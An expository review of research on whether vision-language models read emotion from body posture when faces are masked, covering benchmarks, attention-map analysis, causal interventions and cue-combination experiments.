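The mask lowered the network's score by 0.036 when it had only the face, and the combined version in the last row recovered almost all of that loss. This version also exchanged information between neighbouring video frames, but that contributed little, since the score without the exchange was 0.764. When the researchers gave all eight emotions equal weight, the combined version again nearly matched the score for the unmasked face, at 0.696 against 0.698.

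The result with the face blacked out is the most relevant here, because a medical mask leaves the eyes visible. Using the body alone, the network scored 0.736, keeping 88% of the advantage over guessing that it had with an unmasked face. It was first trained to classify facial expressions on AffectNet, but still learned to use the body. Heatmaps of the regions that influenced its decisions highlighted hands, arms and shoulders.

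This earlier-generation system could only score eight emotions and couldn't answer questions. Kegkeroglou and colleagues trained it on a small number of videos of children, who tend to move more than adults. The result still shows that a network that starts from faces can learn to use the body if its training rewards it for doing so.

### How vision-language models score on BESST

*BESST (Bochum Emotional Stimulus Set)*, by Thoma, Soria Bauser and Suchan (2013), is the closest thing to a body-only test of vision-language models. It contains 565 pictures of bodies from the front and 564 from a 45-degree angle, all with masked faces. The set avoids the crowds, suggestive scenes and face-influenced labels that complicated the tests on HECO and EMOTIC.

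Saim and colleagues tested six models on these pictures with the structured prompt, which gave the smaller models much better scores than the naive prompt. All values are percentages.

| Model | Released | Accuracy | Average precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 57.9 | 64.8 | 52.7 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 2024 | 53.4 | 65.8 | 49.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2025 | 46.9 | 55.5 | 41.6 |
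| Llama-3.2-11B | 2024 | 44.8 | 48.3 | 37.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2025 | 42.7 | 41.2 | 42.4 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 2025 | 28.3 | 53.7 | 28.7 |

Even Janus-Pro, a small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored about twice the 14.3% expected from guessing. None of these models was blind to posture. The larger Llama model beat the smaller one by almost nine points, which suggests that scale helps. (Qwen's F1 must contain a small error. An average F1 can't exceed the midpoint between average precision and average recall, which is just under 42% for this model.)

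Saim and colleagues found that the two best models both heavily favoured the labels Neutral and Sadness, and used Anger, Disgust and Fear much less. Gemini chose Anger and Surprise more often than Llama did. The human raters of BEAST showed no such preference for sadness. 24.4% of their judgements concerned sad bodies, and 25.1% of their answers were "sadness". They had no neutral option, so BEAST can't show whether people would overuse that label too.

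Comparing the models' accuracy with people's is harder. Thoma and colleagues report high recognition for a companion set of computer-generated faces, but that result can't serve as a benchmark for the bodies. Ruhr University Bochum's *The Bochum Emotional Stimulus Set (BESST)* provides the validation data for download with the pictures, so researchers could compare people and models image by image.

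BEAST provides a rough substitute. Its raters scored 90% of the way from chance to a perfect score ((92.5 − 25)/(100 − 25) = 0.90). The same calculation gives 51% for Gemini on BESST and 16% for Janus-Pro. But it corrects for the number of labels, not their difficulty, and BESST includes disgust, which de Gelder and Van den Stock had dropped as too hard. Someone who recognized every angry, frightened, happy and sad body in BESST, but none of the others, would score about 57% before the correction, almost the same as Gemini.

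Gemini's errors don't fit that pattern, because it used Anger and Fear too rarely to have recognized those emotions reliably. On disgust, though, it may have failed for the same reason as people. It mostly labelled disgusted bodies as fearful, sad, surprised or neutral, which may be hard to tell apart from disgust without seeing the wrinkled nose. People would probably beat these models on BESST, but by less than the gap between 92.5% and 57.9% suggests.

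### Failing to look or failing to read

In BESST, the face isn't visible and the prompt asks about the body, and the best of the six models was still wrong on 42% of the pictures. If the models could read posture well but didn't use it, they should have done well under these conditions.

Saim and colleagues also had Gemini describe each BESST picture, then choose a label using only that description. Its average recall fell only slightly, from 58.0% to 55.1%, so the descriptions evidently contained most of the information the model could use. The test can't show whether the descriptions left out visible details or the poses themselves were ambiguous.

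Mime offers a cleaner test, because people find it easy to understand and the face hardly matters. A smile or a frown doesn't show whether someone is pretending to shoot a basketball or play a harp. For *Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?* (June 2025), Cho, Lin and colleagues recorded two actors with motion capture and transferred their movements to animated figures. Their benchmark, MIME, contains 86 actions mimed without props, each in ten versions with different characters, backgrounds and camera angles. It is unrelated to the emotion benchmark of the same name by Jia and colleagues.

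Sixty people took part, and three of them judged each video. With four options and a blank background, people were right 99.6% of the time. The best model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored 52.3%, and GPT-4o Mini scored 41.9%. Guessing would score 25%. When asked to name the action without options, people scored 89.5% and Gemini scored 19.8%.

The models were almost perfect at multiple choice on ordinary footage of the same actions, which included barbells, gyms and the other usual clues. In the animations, a fitting background such as a basketball court raised Gemini's score without answer options from 19.8% to 51.2%, while a misleading one lowered it to 12.8%. People's scores barely changed. The models seem to use the scene as a shortcut, much as critics usually say they use the face.

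Most of the errors began with a wrong description of the movement. Cho and colleagues asked Gemini to describe what it saw before answering, and sorted the results by hand. With a blank background, 54% of its descriptions were only partly right and 16% were completely wrong. In another 13% of cases, the description was correct but the answer was wrong. For example, Gemini described a wind-up and a forward swing but mistook a baseball pitch for bowling. Cho and colleagues give slightly different figures in the paper's introduction, where they attribute 80% of failures to wrong observations and 15% to wrong interpretations.

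However, GPT-4o Mini's multiple-choice score rose from 41.9% to 74.4% after it was given three worked examples, so it must have had some ability that it hadn't been using. Its score without options fell slightly, from 11.6% to 9.3%, so the examples may mainly have taught it how to choose among the options. The animations are also less realistic than the images these models usually train on, and most of the models were small ones from 2024 and early 2025. Still, competition from the face can't explain these failures.

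In *Mind the Motions*, published in November 2025, Lee, Jeong and colleagues present a benchmark that separates the steps more explicitly into detecting a cue, knowing what it can mean, and explaining what it means in a particular scene. They tested the second step without images, by asking language models to match 407 cues from a body-language dictionary to their meanings. For crossed arms, for example, the dictionary lists "feeling insecure or threatened". The models did at least as well as the four psychologists and five graduate students tested.

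Lee and colleagues tested the other two steps with four-second clips from films, sitcoms and reality shows. One task was to say whether a given cue appeared in the clip. Psychologists were right 89% of the time and non-experts 92%, but OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o were right about 45% of the time.

The low scores may reflect the task more than the models. InternVL3-2B, a tiny model, scored 95.6%, and Lee and colleagues suspect that it kept answering "Appears". If so, nearly all the correct answers must have been "Appears", and the low scores may mean only that the OpenAI models tended not to give that answer. A second version, in which the model picks the right cue from several options, doesn't have this problem. On that version, o1 and GPT-4o both scored 64.3%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. The paper gives no human score for it.

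In the explanation task, the model was told the cue and had to say what it meant in the scene. When the cue had a meaning, o1 and GPT-4o were right 64.9% of the time, about the same as non-experts (63.3%) but below psychologists (76.3%). When the cue meant nothing in particular, non-experts recognized this in 73.3% of cases, but the two models did so in only about half. In one example, o1 said that a person who was only sitting forward was showing empathy.

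This is almost the opposite of the BESST result, where the models used the label "Neutral" too often. The wording of the task may explain the difference, because a question that names a cue implies that the cue matters. Either way, the models' tendency to label bodies "Neutral" doesn't seem to be fixed.

*Mind the Motions* is weaker evidence about bodies than the mime test. Its clips show faces, some of its cues are facial, and one of the cues o1 missed was a smile. Its answers also depend on a single popular dictionary, in which upward-pointing toes can signal "joyful anticipation". But its results make it unlikely that the models' errors come from a lack of general knowledge. The models have learned from text what body language is supposed to mean, but have more trouble recognizing it in a picture.

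### What models assume when they see no face

A model that gets little information from the body but still has to answer may fall back on an assumption. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji studied this with gender instead of emotion in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (May 2026). They used Google's image generator to create pictures of faceless or obscured workers in 15 occupations, and had a person discard any image with visible signs of gender. They then tested four open models from 2024 and early 2025, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

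When the researchers asked only what the person was doing, three of the four models almost never mentioned gender. The fourth, LLaVA, called 80% of the delivery drivers male. The results changed when they asked, "If you had to guess, is this person male or female?"

| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | Images the models called male |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 100% |
| Scientist | 49% | 88–98% |
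| Florist | 66% | 82–88% |
| Librarian | 85% | 52–78% |
| Nurse | 87% | 33–58% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88–97% |
| Makeup artist | 98% | 12–40% |

The ranges cover the four models. Job stereotypes alone can't explain these answers, because the models labeled most hairdressers male. One Qwen model wrote that flower shops are "typically associated with women" but still labeled the florist a man.

The generated figures may have had slightly masculine builds that the person checking them didn't notice. To address this concern, Marin-Llobet and colleagues repeated the test with real photographs of construction workers and nurses, and the answers closely matched those for the generated images (r = 0.90). They did not repeat it with real photographs of hairdressers or florists, for whom the default to male is most surprising.

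The study shows how much a model's answer about a faceless person can depend on being forced to give one. It doesn't measure how well models read bodies, because its pictures have no correct answer. Some of the "Neutral" answers on masked photographs could also be defaults that models give because they have to answer.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues also compared the models' visual tokens at each layer with lists of male and female words. For florists and hairdressers, the tokens were closer to the female words in the middle layers, but this faded or reversed towards the final layers, and the models answered "male". When the researchers added a female direction to the tokens in the middle layers, a male answer changed to female, while a random change of the same kind did not have this effect.

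Clothing also mattered. In one of the Qwen models, a pink hat roughly halved a construction worker's association with men, and pink scrubs instead of blue ones more than doubled a nurse's association with women.

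## What attention maps show, and what they cannot prove

When a model gives the wrong emotion for a masked photograph, it may have given the body too little weight, or it may have weighted the body heavily and misread it. Saim and colleagues made attention maps for Llama-3.2-11B (2024) and concluded that the model favours the face even when a mask covers it. The maps are a reasonable clue about where this one model's attention goes, but they are poor evidence about why its answers are wrong.

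### The Llama maps

Saim and colleagues showed the model each photograph, asked "What is the emotion displayed in the image?", and recorded the attention weights in its cross-attention layers. They resized every photograph to 560×560 pixels because Llama splits larger images into tiles. At 14×14 pixels per patch, each photograph became 1,600 visual tokens. For each layer, they averaged each visual token's weights over all heads and text tokens, then laid the 1,600 averages over the photograph as a heatmap.

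When faces were visible, attention in layers 13 to 28 concentrated on the face, especially the mouth. Four of Llama-3.2-11B's eight cross-attention layers fall in this range. After Saim and colleagues masked the faces, attention in some photographs stayed on the mask and the area right around it. In others, it left the face but didn't increase on the body.

They also write that attention to "non-facial regions" stayed at its baseline level, which can't be true of the second pattern. Llama's cross-attention weights add up to 1 across the visual tokens, so attention that leaves the face has to go elsewhere in the image. They presumably mean that it didn't go to the body. If it went to the scene, that isn't necessarily a failure, because a birthday cake can be better evidence of a feeling than a half-hidden torso.

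The strength of both patterns is hard to judge because the paper prints only a few example heatmaps, all from layer 13. It doesn't report what share of attention the face, the mask or the body received, how many photographs the researchers examined, or how often each pattern occurred.

The plain question also differs from the prompts in the accuracy tests. The naive prompt for masked images told the model to leave out the masked areas, and the structured prompt asked about the body. Either prompt could have shifted the model's attention, but Saim and colleagues made no maps with them. They write that the structured prompt redirects attention to the body, but they base this on the model's written answers, which mention more body parts, and not on attention weights.

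### Putting numbers on a heatmap

An invented example shows what region-level statistics could add. Suppose the face of the man on the bench measures 84×84 pixels and fills 6×6 = 36 of the picture's 1,600 patches, or 2.25%. If the face receives 18% of the attention, its share of the attention is eight times its share of the area (18/2.25 = 8). Suppose also that his body fills 240 patches, or 15%, and receives 22% of the attention.

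The table shows three possible outcomes when a mask covers the face. Each cell gives a region's share of attention, followed by the ratio of that share to the region's area.

| Region | Share of picture | Before masking | Moves to the body | Stays at the mask | Goes to the background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face or mask | 2.25% | 18% (8.0) | 4% (1.8) | 17% (7.6) | 3% (1.3) |
| Body | 15% | 22% (1.5) | 36% (2.4) | 22% (1.5) | 22% (1.5) |
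| Rest of picture | 82.75% | 60% (0.7) | 60% (0.7) | 61% (0.7) | 75% (0.9) |

Successful redistribution would look like the "moves to the body" column, where all 14 points that leave the face go to the body. The last two columns match the patterns that Saim and colleagues describe. They had most of the data needed for such a table on real photographs, since YuNet supplied a rectangle for each face and EMOTIC includes one for each person.

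Even a ratio of eight is hard to interpret without knowing where the model attends when nobody asks about emotion. To account for this, Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, divided the attention each patch received during a question by the attention it received during the instruction "Write a general description of the image." They then compared the relevant region with all other boxes of the same size. For the man on the bench, a result near 1 would mean that the emotion question draws no more attention to his face than a request for a caption does.

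### Where people look

People look at faces too. In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 49 students viewing 200 photographs, each showing at least one person. In a "social" task, 27 students picked a person and said what that person was paying attention to. The other 22 described the scene.

The researchers then tested how well different maps predicted where each student looked. Some were attention maps from Molmo 7B-D (2024) and Qwen3.5 9B (2026). Others were simpler and marked only the faces, only the outlines of the people, or only the area where students looked on average in the other photographs, which is mostly the middle. The table gives each map's correlation with students' gaze as a percentage of the average correlation between two students' gaze. The last two columns correct for the general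 tendency to look at the middle of a picture.

| Map | Social task | Description task | Social, corrected | Description, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines of people | 98% | 80% | 92% | 72% |
| Faces only | 87% | 79% | 67% | 54% |
| Average gaze | 74% | 94% | −2% | −3% |
| Molmo 7B-D | 86% | 94% | 78% | 89% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 76% | 66% | 54% | 32% |

In the social task, a map that marked only the faces predicted gaze about as well as Molmo's attention did. People therefore concentrate on faces too, and doing so isn't a fault in itself. But the outlines of whole people predicted gaze better than the faces alone, especially after the correction, so the students didn't look only at faces.

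These percentages don't measure how concentrated a map is. Christian and colleagues also trained four small captioning models. Two of them wrote the text with an LSTM, an older type of network. The LSTM models spread their attention almost evenly over all 196 patches of the picture, yet one of them scored 89% in both tasks. The students' gaze was far narrower, equivalent to about 18 patches in the social task. A nearly flat map can score well because the correlation covers the whole picture, including the large areas where hardly anyone looks.

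The human benchmark is also low, since gaze correlated at only 0.27 on average between pairs of students in the social task. The figures for Molmo and Qwen each come from the one attention head that best matched human gaze, out of 784 in Molmo and 128 in Qwen, so they don't describe the models' attention as a whole.

The task is the biggest limitation in applying these results to emotion. Students had to work out what someone was attending to, and eye and head direction are good evidence for that. They might look elsewhere if they had to judge a feeling. None of the faces was masked, either. To decide whether Llama's attention around a mask is unusual, we would need to know where people look when a face is covered, since some may well stare at the grey block too.

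### Attention that follows the task

Newer models can shift their attention when their instructions change. In *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking (2025) and Gemma-4-26B (2026) on 4,887 everyday scenes. The models had to point to where they would look, either to find a named object or to remember the scene for a later test. An eye tracker had recorded the gaze of ten people as they searched each scene and ten others as they memorized it.

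In scenes that contained the object, Qwen's search points correlated at .73 with the gaze of people searching the scene, but only at .15 with the gaze of people memorizing it. Its memorizing points correlated more with the memorizers' gaze (.48) than with the searchers' (.35). Gemma's results were similar. Finding a visible object is a fairly easy test, but the effect also held when the object was absent and the models had to point to where it might be (.45 against .19 for Qwen).

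Zhang then built maps from the attention weights inside the models. These maps mostly matched human gaze less well than the points did, but showed the same crossover. In search tasks where the object was present, Qwen's attention correlated at .53 with searchers' gaze and .13 with memorizers'. When the object was absent, the correlations were closer, at .21 and .15.

These maps involved much more selection than Saim and colleagues' averages. Zhang chose the layers that best matched human gaze on 54 pilot images, subtracted the attention that came from the rest of the prompt, and gave more weight to heads with concentrated attention. The results show that some of the models' attention contains information about the goal, but they don't show that the models' attention as a whole looks human.

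The search scenes deliberately contained no people or animals, so the study provides no direct evidence about faces. Its results still make it risky to generalize from Llama's behaviour under one question to all vision-language models. The search prompt also named the object, whereas "What is the emotion displayed in the image?" doesn't mention posture. A closer comparison would ask Llama about the man's shoulders and check whether its attention moves to them.

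In *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*, Wang and Vallejo (2026) asked GPT-4o (2024) to list points where people would likely look in 33 scenes, such as streets and corridors. Maps made from these points correlated at about .52 with the average gaze of ten students. But the prompt listed faces among the things that attract the eye. The points are also part of the model's written answer, so they could come from general knowledge about people and don't reveal the model's attention weights.

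### Attention sinks and averages

Attention sinks, which receive high weights without carrying relevant content, can make a heatmap misleading. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied them in several models, including LLaVA-1.5 (2023), Qwen2-VL (2024) and InternVL2 (2024). In LLaVA's maps, the same few background patches received high weights for both the word "knife" and the word "cup".

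They found that such tokens have a recognizable hidden state, which is the vector that represents a token at a given layer. A few positions in this vector hold extremely large numbers. The researchers measured this for each token with

φ(x) = max |x[d]| / √(mean of all x[i]²)

where x is the hidden state and d ranges over the few positions known to behave this way. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, these are positions 1,415 and 2,533 out of 4,096. The marker token at the beginning of every text, a well-known sink in language models, has its large values in the same positions. Kang and colleagues counted a token as a sink if φ was at least 20. At that threshold, one number out of 4,096 accounts for about a tenth of the vector's total squared length (20²/4,096 ≈ 0.10).

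Kang and colleagues tested whether the sinks mattered by blocking the text tokens from attending to them. The model's performance barely changed, but blocking the same number of randomly chosen visual tokens reduced it significantly. They also measured how much each visual token added to the text tokens, which depends on its content as well as its attention weight. The sinks added much less than other visual tokens.

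Sinks are unlikely to explain why Llama's attention concentrated on visible mouths, because Kang and colleagues found sinks mostly in background areas that contain little information. But a mask of uniform colour also contains little information, so it may have created new sinks. Saim and colleagues instead interpret attention at the mask as an attempt to extract information from the missing face.

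Nobody seems to have tested this. Kang and colleagues didn't include Llama 3.2, and their method may not carry over directly, because Llama 3.2's visual tokens never pass through the language model's layers. But earlier work on Llama-3.2-11B found that some visual tokens get high attention weights whatever the question. A simple check would be to show the model the masked photograph and ask what colour the bench is. If the mask receives just as much attention, the question about emotion isn't the reason.

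Averaging over heads can hide a real shift. Suppose a layer has 32 heads, and after masking, two heads increase their attention to the man's shoulders from 10% to 60% and the other 30 don't change. The average rises by only about 3 points (2 × 50/32), which would be hard to see on a heatmap. Yet those two heads might supply most of the information the model uses to name the emotion. Heads have different functions. When Kang and colleagues shifted attention from sinks to other visual tokens in every head of LLaVA, the model could no longer produce usable answers, but it still could when they made the same change only in selected heads.

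Averaging over text tokens causes a similar problem. In the plain question Saim and colleagues used, the attention from "emotion" counts no more than the attention from "the" or "is".

### Does attention explain the answer?

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace found that, in neural networks that classify text, attention weights often agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance. They could also often find very different weights that left the network's prediction almost unchanged. If two very different heatmaps go with the same answer, it is hard to call either one the reason for it.

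Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied later that year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They pointed out that a network learns its attention weights together with its other parts, so replacing the weights by hand for one example doesn't show that the trained network could have worked that way. They also argued that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one.

Both papers make a valid point, and their disagreement is partly about what an explanation should do. A heatmap can suggest a plausible account of how a model reached its answer, but it cannot show whether the answer would change without the face.

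A second problem is that models often attend to the right place and still answer wrongly. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues tested four models from 2023 on questions about text in photographs, such as the words on a sign. In most layers of all four, the area with the answer received more attention than other areas of the same size. This was about equally true whether the model answered correctly or not.

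The models seem to have located the text but failed to read it. LLaVA-1.5 answered 50.7% of the questions correctly when the text filled at least 5% of the image, but only 39.4% when it filled less than 0.5%. When Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues added an enlarged crop of the area around the text, its accuracy on the smallest text rose to 70.0%.

*Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) similarly reports that the deeper layers of the models it tested focused on the relevant evidence, but the models often failed to use it. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) on counting things in pictures that contradict common knowledge, such as pictures of three-legged animals. The model's attention in the final layer fell on the right details, but memorized knowledge strongly influenced its answers.

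These studies weaken the link between the Llama heatmaps and the drop in accuracy. Saim and colleagues didn't compare the maps for masked photographs that Llama got right with the maps for those it got wrong. If the two sets look alike, as they did in the study of text in photographs, misplaced attention is a weak explanation for the drop. A map with plenty of attention on the body wouldn't prove that the model can read posture either, because the models that misdescribed mimed actions may well have attended to the moving arms.

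### Tests that could show reliance on the face

The simplest causal test is to block the model's attention to the face. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which adds minus infinity to the scores of the chosen tokens before the softmax. Those tokens then have attention weights of zero, and the remaining weights grow so that they add up to 1. In the earlier example, the face, shoulder and wall tokens had weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Blocking the face token would raise the shoulder's weight to 0.73 and the wall's to 0.27.

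For the man on the bench, researchers could repeat the question while blocking one group of visual tokens at a time: first the 36 on his face, then 36 on the wall as a control, then those on his body. If the answer changes from "Sadness" to "Neutral" only when they block the face, the model depends on the face tokens. Unlike face masking, this test leaves the photograph intact.

Blocked information can still reach the answer by other routes. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) describes a test that stopped the final token from drawing on the question, but tokens between the question and the answer had already copied some of the question's content and passed it on. In Qwen or Gemma, a token on the man's neck could pass on information about his mouth in the same way. The image encoder may also have already spread that information to other image tokens. So the model may have used the face even if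 blocking it has no effect.

*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that blocking a route shows how much the model's performance suffers without it, but not whether the model normally uses it. The paper therefore also uses patching, which replaces the hidden states of some tokens with those from a different version of the input. For example, researchers could edit the photograph so that the man smiles but keeps his slumped shoulders, then copy only the face tokens from the edited version into a run with the original. If the answer becomes "Happiness", the face tokens are enough to override the posture. Copying only the tokens outside the face would show how far information about the smile had spread.

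A few studies have run causal tests on emotional images. In *Interpreting and Enhancing Emotional Circuits in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected images with distinct emotional expressions and used Google's image editor to make neutral copies. They then patched hidden states from the emotional version into Qwen3-VL-4B (2025) while it processed the neutral one, and measured how much more often the model's response expressed the right emotion.

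| Layers | Tokens with the largest effect | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | Visual tokens | 15.0% |
| 8–18 | Tokens of the question | 16.2% |
| 19–35 | Last token before the answer | 17.3% |

Emotional information apparently moves from the image to the question and then to the answer. Zhang, Sun and colleagues also identified a small set of heads that carry much of it. Knocking out these heads made the model markedly worse at expressing anger in response to angry images, while knocking out the same number of random heads made almost no difference. This is much better evidence than a heatmap that particular heads matter, and another reason to distrust averages over all heads.

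The patching test doesn't show whether the emotional information came from the face, because the researchers patched all the visual tokens together. It picks up whatever the image editor changed, which could be a frown, a clenched fist or both.

Other interventions have the same limitation. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) adds a vector representing an emotion to every visual token while a model processes a picture of a face. This can test whether the vector affects the model's answer, but not which part of a person the model uses. *Causal Supervision of Attention for Affective Behaviour Analysis* (2026) trains an emotion-recognition system by comparing its predictions before and after replacing its attention weights. The comparison resembles Jain and Wallace's, but it is meant to improve the system's attention,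 not to find out whether a general-purpose model favours the face.

Changing attention weights can change a model's answers. In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B (2025) by trial and error on games and navigation tasks. The model improved by up to about 11 percentage points on questions about what was in images, and its attention to visual tokens rose slightly. When the researchers directly raised the original model's attention to all visual tokens, without this training, they reproduced part of the improvement. But they changed only how much the model attended to the image as a whole, not which parts it attended to.

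No published study appears to have blocked a vision-language model's attention to the face alone and compared the result with blocking the body. Llama-3.2-11B would be convenient for this test because its visual tokens don't exchange information after they leave the encoder. If the face tokens were blocked for every text token in all eight cross-attention layers, the only information about the face still available would be what the encoder had already spread to the tokens for the rest of the picture.

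## Experiments in which visual cues disagree

Unlike blocking a model's attention to the face, testing it with conflicting cues requires only pictures, not access to its parameters. Suppose someone edits the photograph of the man on the bench so that he smiles broadly but keeps his slumped shoulders, and then asks a model what he feels. The answer "happiness" would suggest that the model relied on the face, and "sadness" that it relied on the body.

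This is more direct than face masking, because both cues stay in the picture and missing evidence can't explain the answer.

Researchers still need to know how well the model reads each cue alone, because any sensible observer would go by a broad smile over a slight slump. They also have to record which answer the model gives, because accuracy drops in many kinds of conflict. In *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (2025), mean accuracy fell from 85% when an image and a text agreed to 57% when they didn't. Some conflicts have no right answer. The smiling man with slumped shoulders may be both amused and tired. Wang and Zhou (2026) point out in *Beyond Multimodal Emotion Conflict* that conflicting signals can come from mixed emotions or a personal style of expression.

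### How much weight each cue should get

Psychologists compare people's choices in such tests with an ideal rule, in which each cue counts in proportion to its reliability. For a face and a body, the rule is

w_face = (1/σ²_face) / (1/σ²_face + 1/σ²_body)

where σ is the typical error an observer makes when judging from that cue alone, and 1/σ² is the cue's reliability. The body gets the rest of the weight.

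For example, an observer might rate how positive the man feels on a scale from −1 to 1. The smile suggests 0.8 and the slump suggests −0.6. The estimate from the body has a typical error of 0.4. The table shows how the rating changes as the face becomes harder to see.

| Face | Typical error for the face | Weight of face | Weight of body | Combined rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.52 |
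| Blurred | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.32 |
| Fully masked | Infinite | 0 | 1 | −0.60 |

If the two errors are independent, the combined rating has a variance of w²σ²_face + (1 − w)²σ²_body, where w is the weight given to the face. The rule gives the w that minimizes this variance.

A fully masked face should therefore get a weight of zero. A model that answers "Neutral" because the masking block shows no smile would be mistaking a missing expression for a neutral one. But "Neutral" can be a reasonable answer if the body gives little evidence of emotion and most people in such pictures are calm.

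The rule also assumes that both cues are about the same thing. If the man is amused and tired, averaging the smile and the slump into "mildly pleased" describes neither feeling. People seem to allow for this. They combine two signals more fully when the signals are more likely to share a source, according to a review of the human evidence in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026).

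### Whether models follow the rule

In the same paper, published in September 2026, Xie and Alanwar tested the rule on six vision-language models. Each model estimated the position of a marker on a ruled line. The image showed the marker as a blob, and a sentence gave an interval that contained it. They made the blob blurrier and the interval wider in six steps each. To calculate the ideal weights, they measured each model's errors with each cue alone. They then made the two cues disagree slightly and worked out from the answers how much weight each model gave the image.

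All six models gave the image more weight when the ideal rule did, but they adjusted their weights too little. A slope of 1 would mean that a model's weights change as much as the ideal weights, and a slope of 0 would mean that they don't change.

| Model | Released | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 2025 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2025 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2025 | 0.43 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 2025 | 0.35 |
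| Idefics3-8B | 2024 | 0.25 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 2025 | 0.11 |

These slopes are based on the assumption that the marker is equally likely to be anywhere in the stated interval. If it is more likely to be near the middle, the slopes range from 0.23 to 0.99.

Between 39% and 78% of the answers were exactly the midpoint of the interval in the text. An average weight of 0.3 on the image can therefore mean that the model took most of its answers from the text and the rest from the image.

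When the researchers removed the ruler, which made the image nearly useless, five models gave the image an average weight between 0 and 0.07, slightly less than the ideal. So models can ignore a cue they can't read, as they should with a masked face. In this test, though, they could use a written sentence instead, which is much easier for them to read than a posture.

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, looked at the probabilities behind the answers. They gave four small open models from 2025 and 2026 an image and a passage that supported different answers, such as a photograph of a blue sky and a description of a grey one. They then predicted each model's preference with

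preference = β_text × e_text + β_image × e_image + prior

The preference is the log-odds of one answer over the other. Each e is the strength of the evidence from one source, which the researchers measured by giving the model only that source. Each β is the weight the model puts on that source, and the prior is the model's preference when it has neither source.

This simple sum accounted for 80% to 86% of the variation in three of the models and 69% in Gemma-3-4B. A rule that followed only the more confident source did much worse. The models apparently blend the two sources internally. This is compatible with the copying that Xie and Alanwar saw, because a written answer has to give a single value.

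The formula separates the strength of the evidence from any bias in how a model weights its source, two things that are easy to confuse in the debate about faces. Qwen3.5-4B (2026) gave text only 56% to 68% of the weight it gave images, but it still preferred the text's answer on one of the three sets of questions because the text there supplied much stronger evidence.

The same could happen with a face and a body. Suppose the smile supports "Happiness" with a strength of 3, the slump supports "Sadness" with a strength of 1, and the model weights the body twice as heavily as the face (1 against 0.5). The total is 0.5 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 0.5 in favour of "Happiness", which gives it a probability of 62%. The model would appear to favour the face, even though it is biased towards the body.

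The weights also stayed about the same when Barua and colleagues blacked out parts of the image instead of blurring it. If this holds for faces, masking a face would remove its evidence and leave the prior and the evidence from the body. A model that reads bodies poorly would then mostly give its default answer, even if it had no bias towards the face.

The earlier study *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) likewise found that capable models often adjust to noisy cues as a Bayesian observer would, but that highly accurate models aren't necessarily robust. None of these experiments tested conflicting cues from different parts of a person.

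### Head direction against eye direction

The most careful test of conflicting cues within the head concerns where someone is looking. For *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) took 1,360 photographs of a man at a table with two, three or four objects. In each, he looked at one object, and the model had to pick that object's name from a list. The study was first posted in June 2025 and later extended to OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

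In some photographs, the man held his head however he liked. In others, he turned both his head and eyes towards the same object. In the photographs where the cues conflicted, he kept his head pointed at one object and moved only his eyes to the others. Any difference in a model's answers within such a series must come from the change in his eye direction.

Each model received every photograph 16 times with differently worded prompts, which gave 21,760 answers per model. The table shows percentage accuracy on the photographs with a natural head position.

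| | Two objects | Three objects | Four objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94 | 88 | 76 |
| GPT-5.2 (2025) | 64 | 46 | 31 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 65 | 41 | 30 |
| InternLM-XComposer2-VL-7B (2024) | 64 | 43 | 29 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash (2025) | 62 | 43 | 30 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B (2025) | 59 | 39 | 28 |
| Guessing | 50 | 33 | 25 |

The human scores come from 59 people who saw pilot photographs of about the same difficulty. With four objects, people got 68% of the way from chance to a perfect score, and GPT-5.2 got 8%. Of the 111 models also tested on the pilot photographs, 94 did no better than chance.

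To find out whether the models were following the head, the researchers looked for four signs. Three appeared in all five models:

- When only the eyes moved, the models repeated their previous answer more often than chance would predict.
- They were more accurate when the head and eyes pointed at the same object.
- Their answers landed farther from the right object when the head pointed farther away from it.

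GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-30B also showed the fourth sign. When there were at least three objects, they chose the object the man's head pointed at more often than the object he was looking at.

The researchers also tested whether the eyes had any influence. They found none for GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-30B, which they classified as "Head-only". GPT-4o and InternLM responded slightly to the eyes but mostly followed the head, and GLM's pattern was unclear. GPT-5.2 therefore depended more on the head than the older GPT-4o did.

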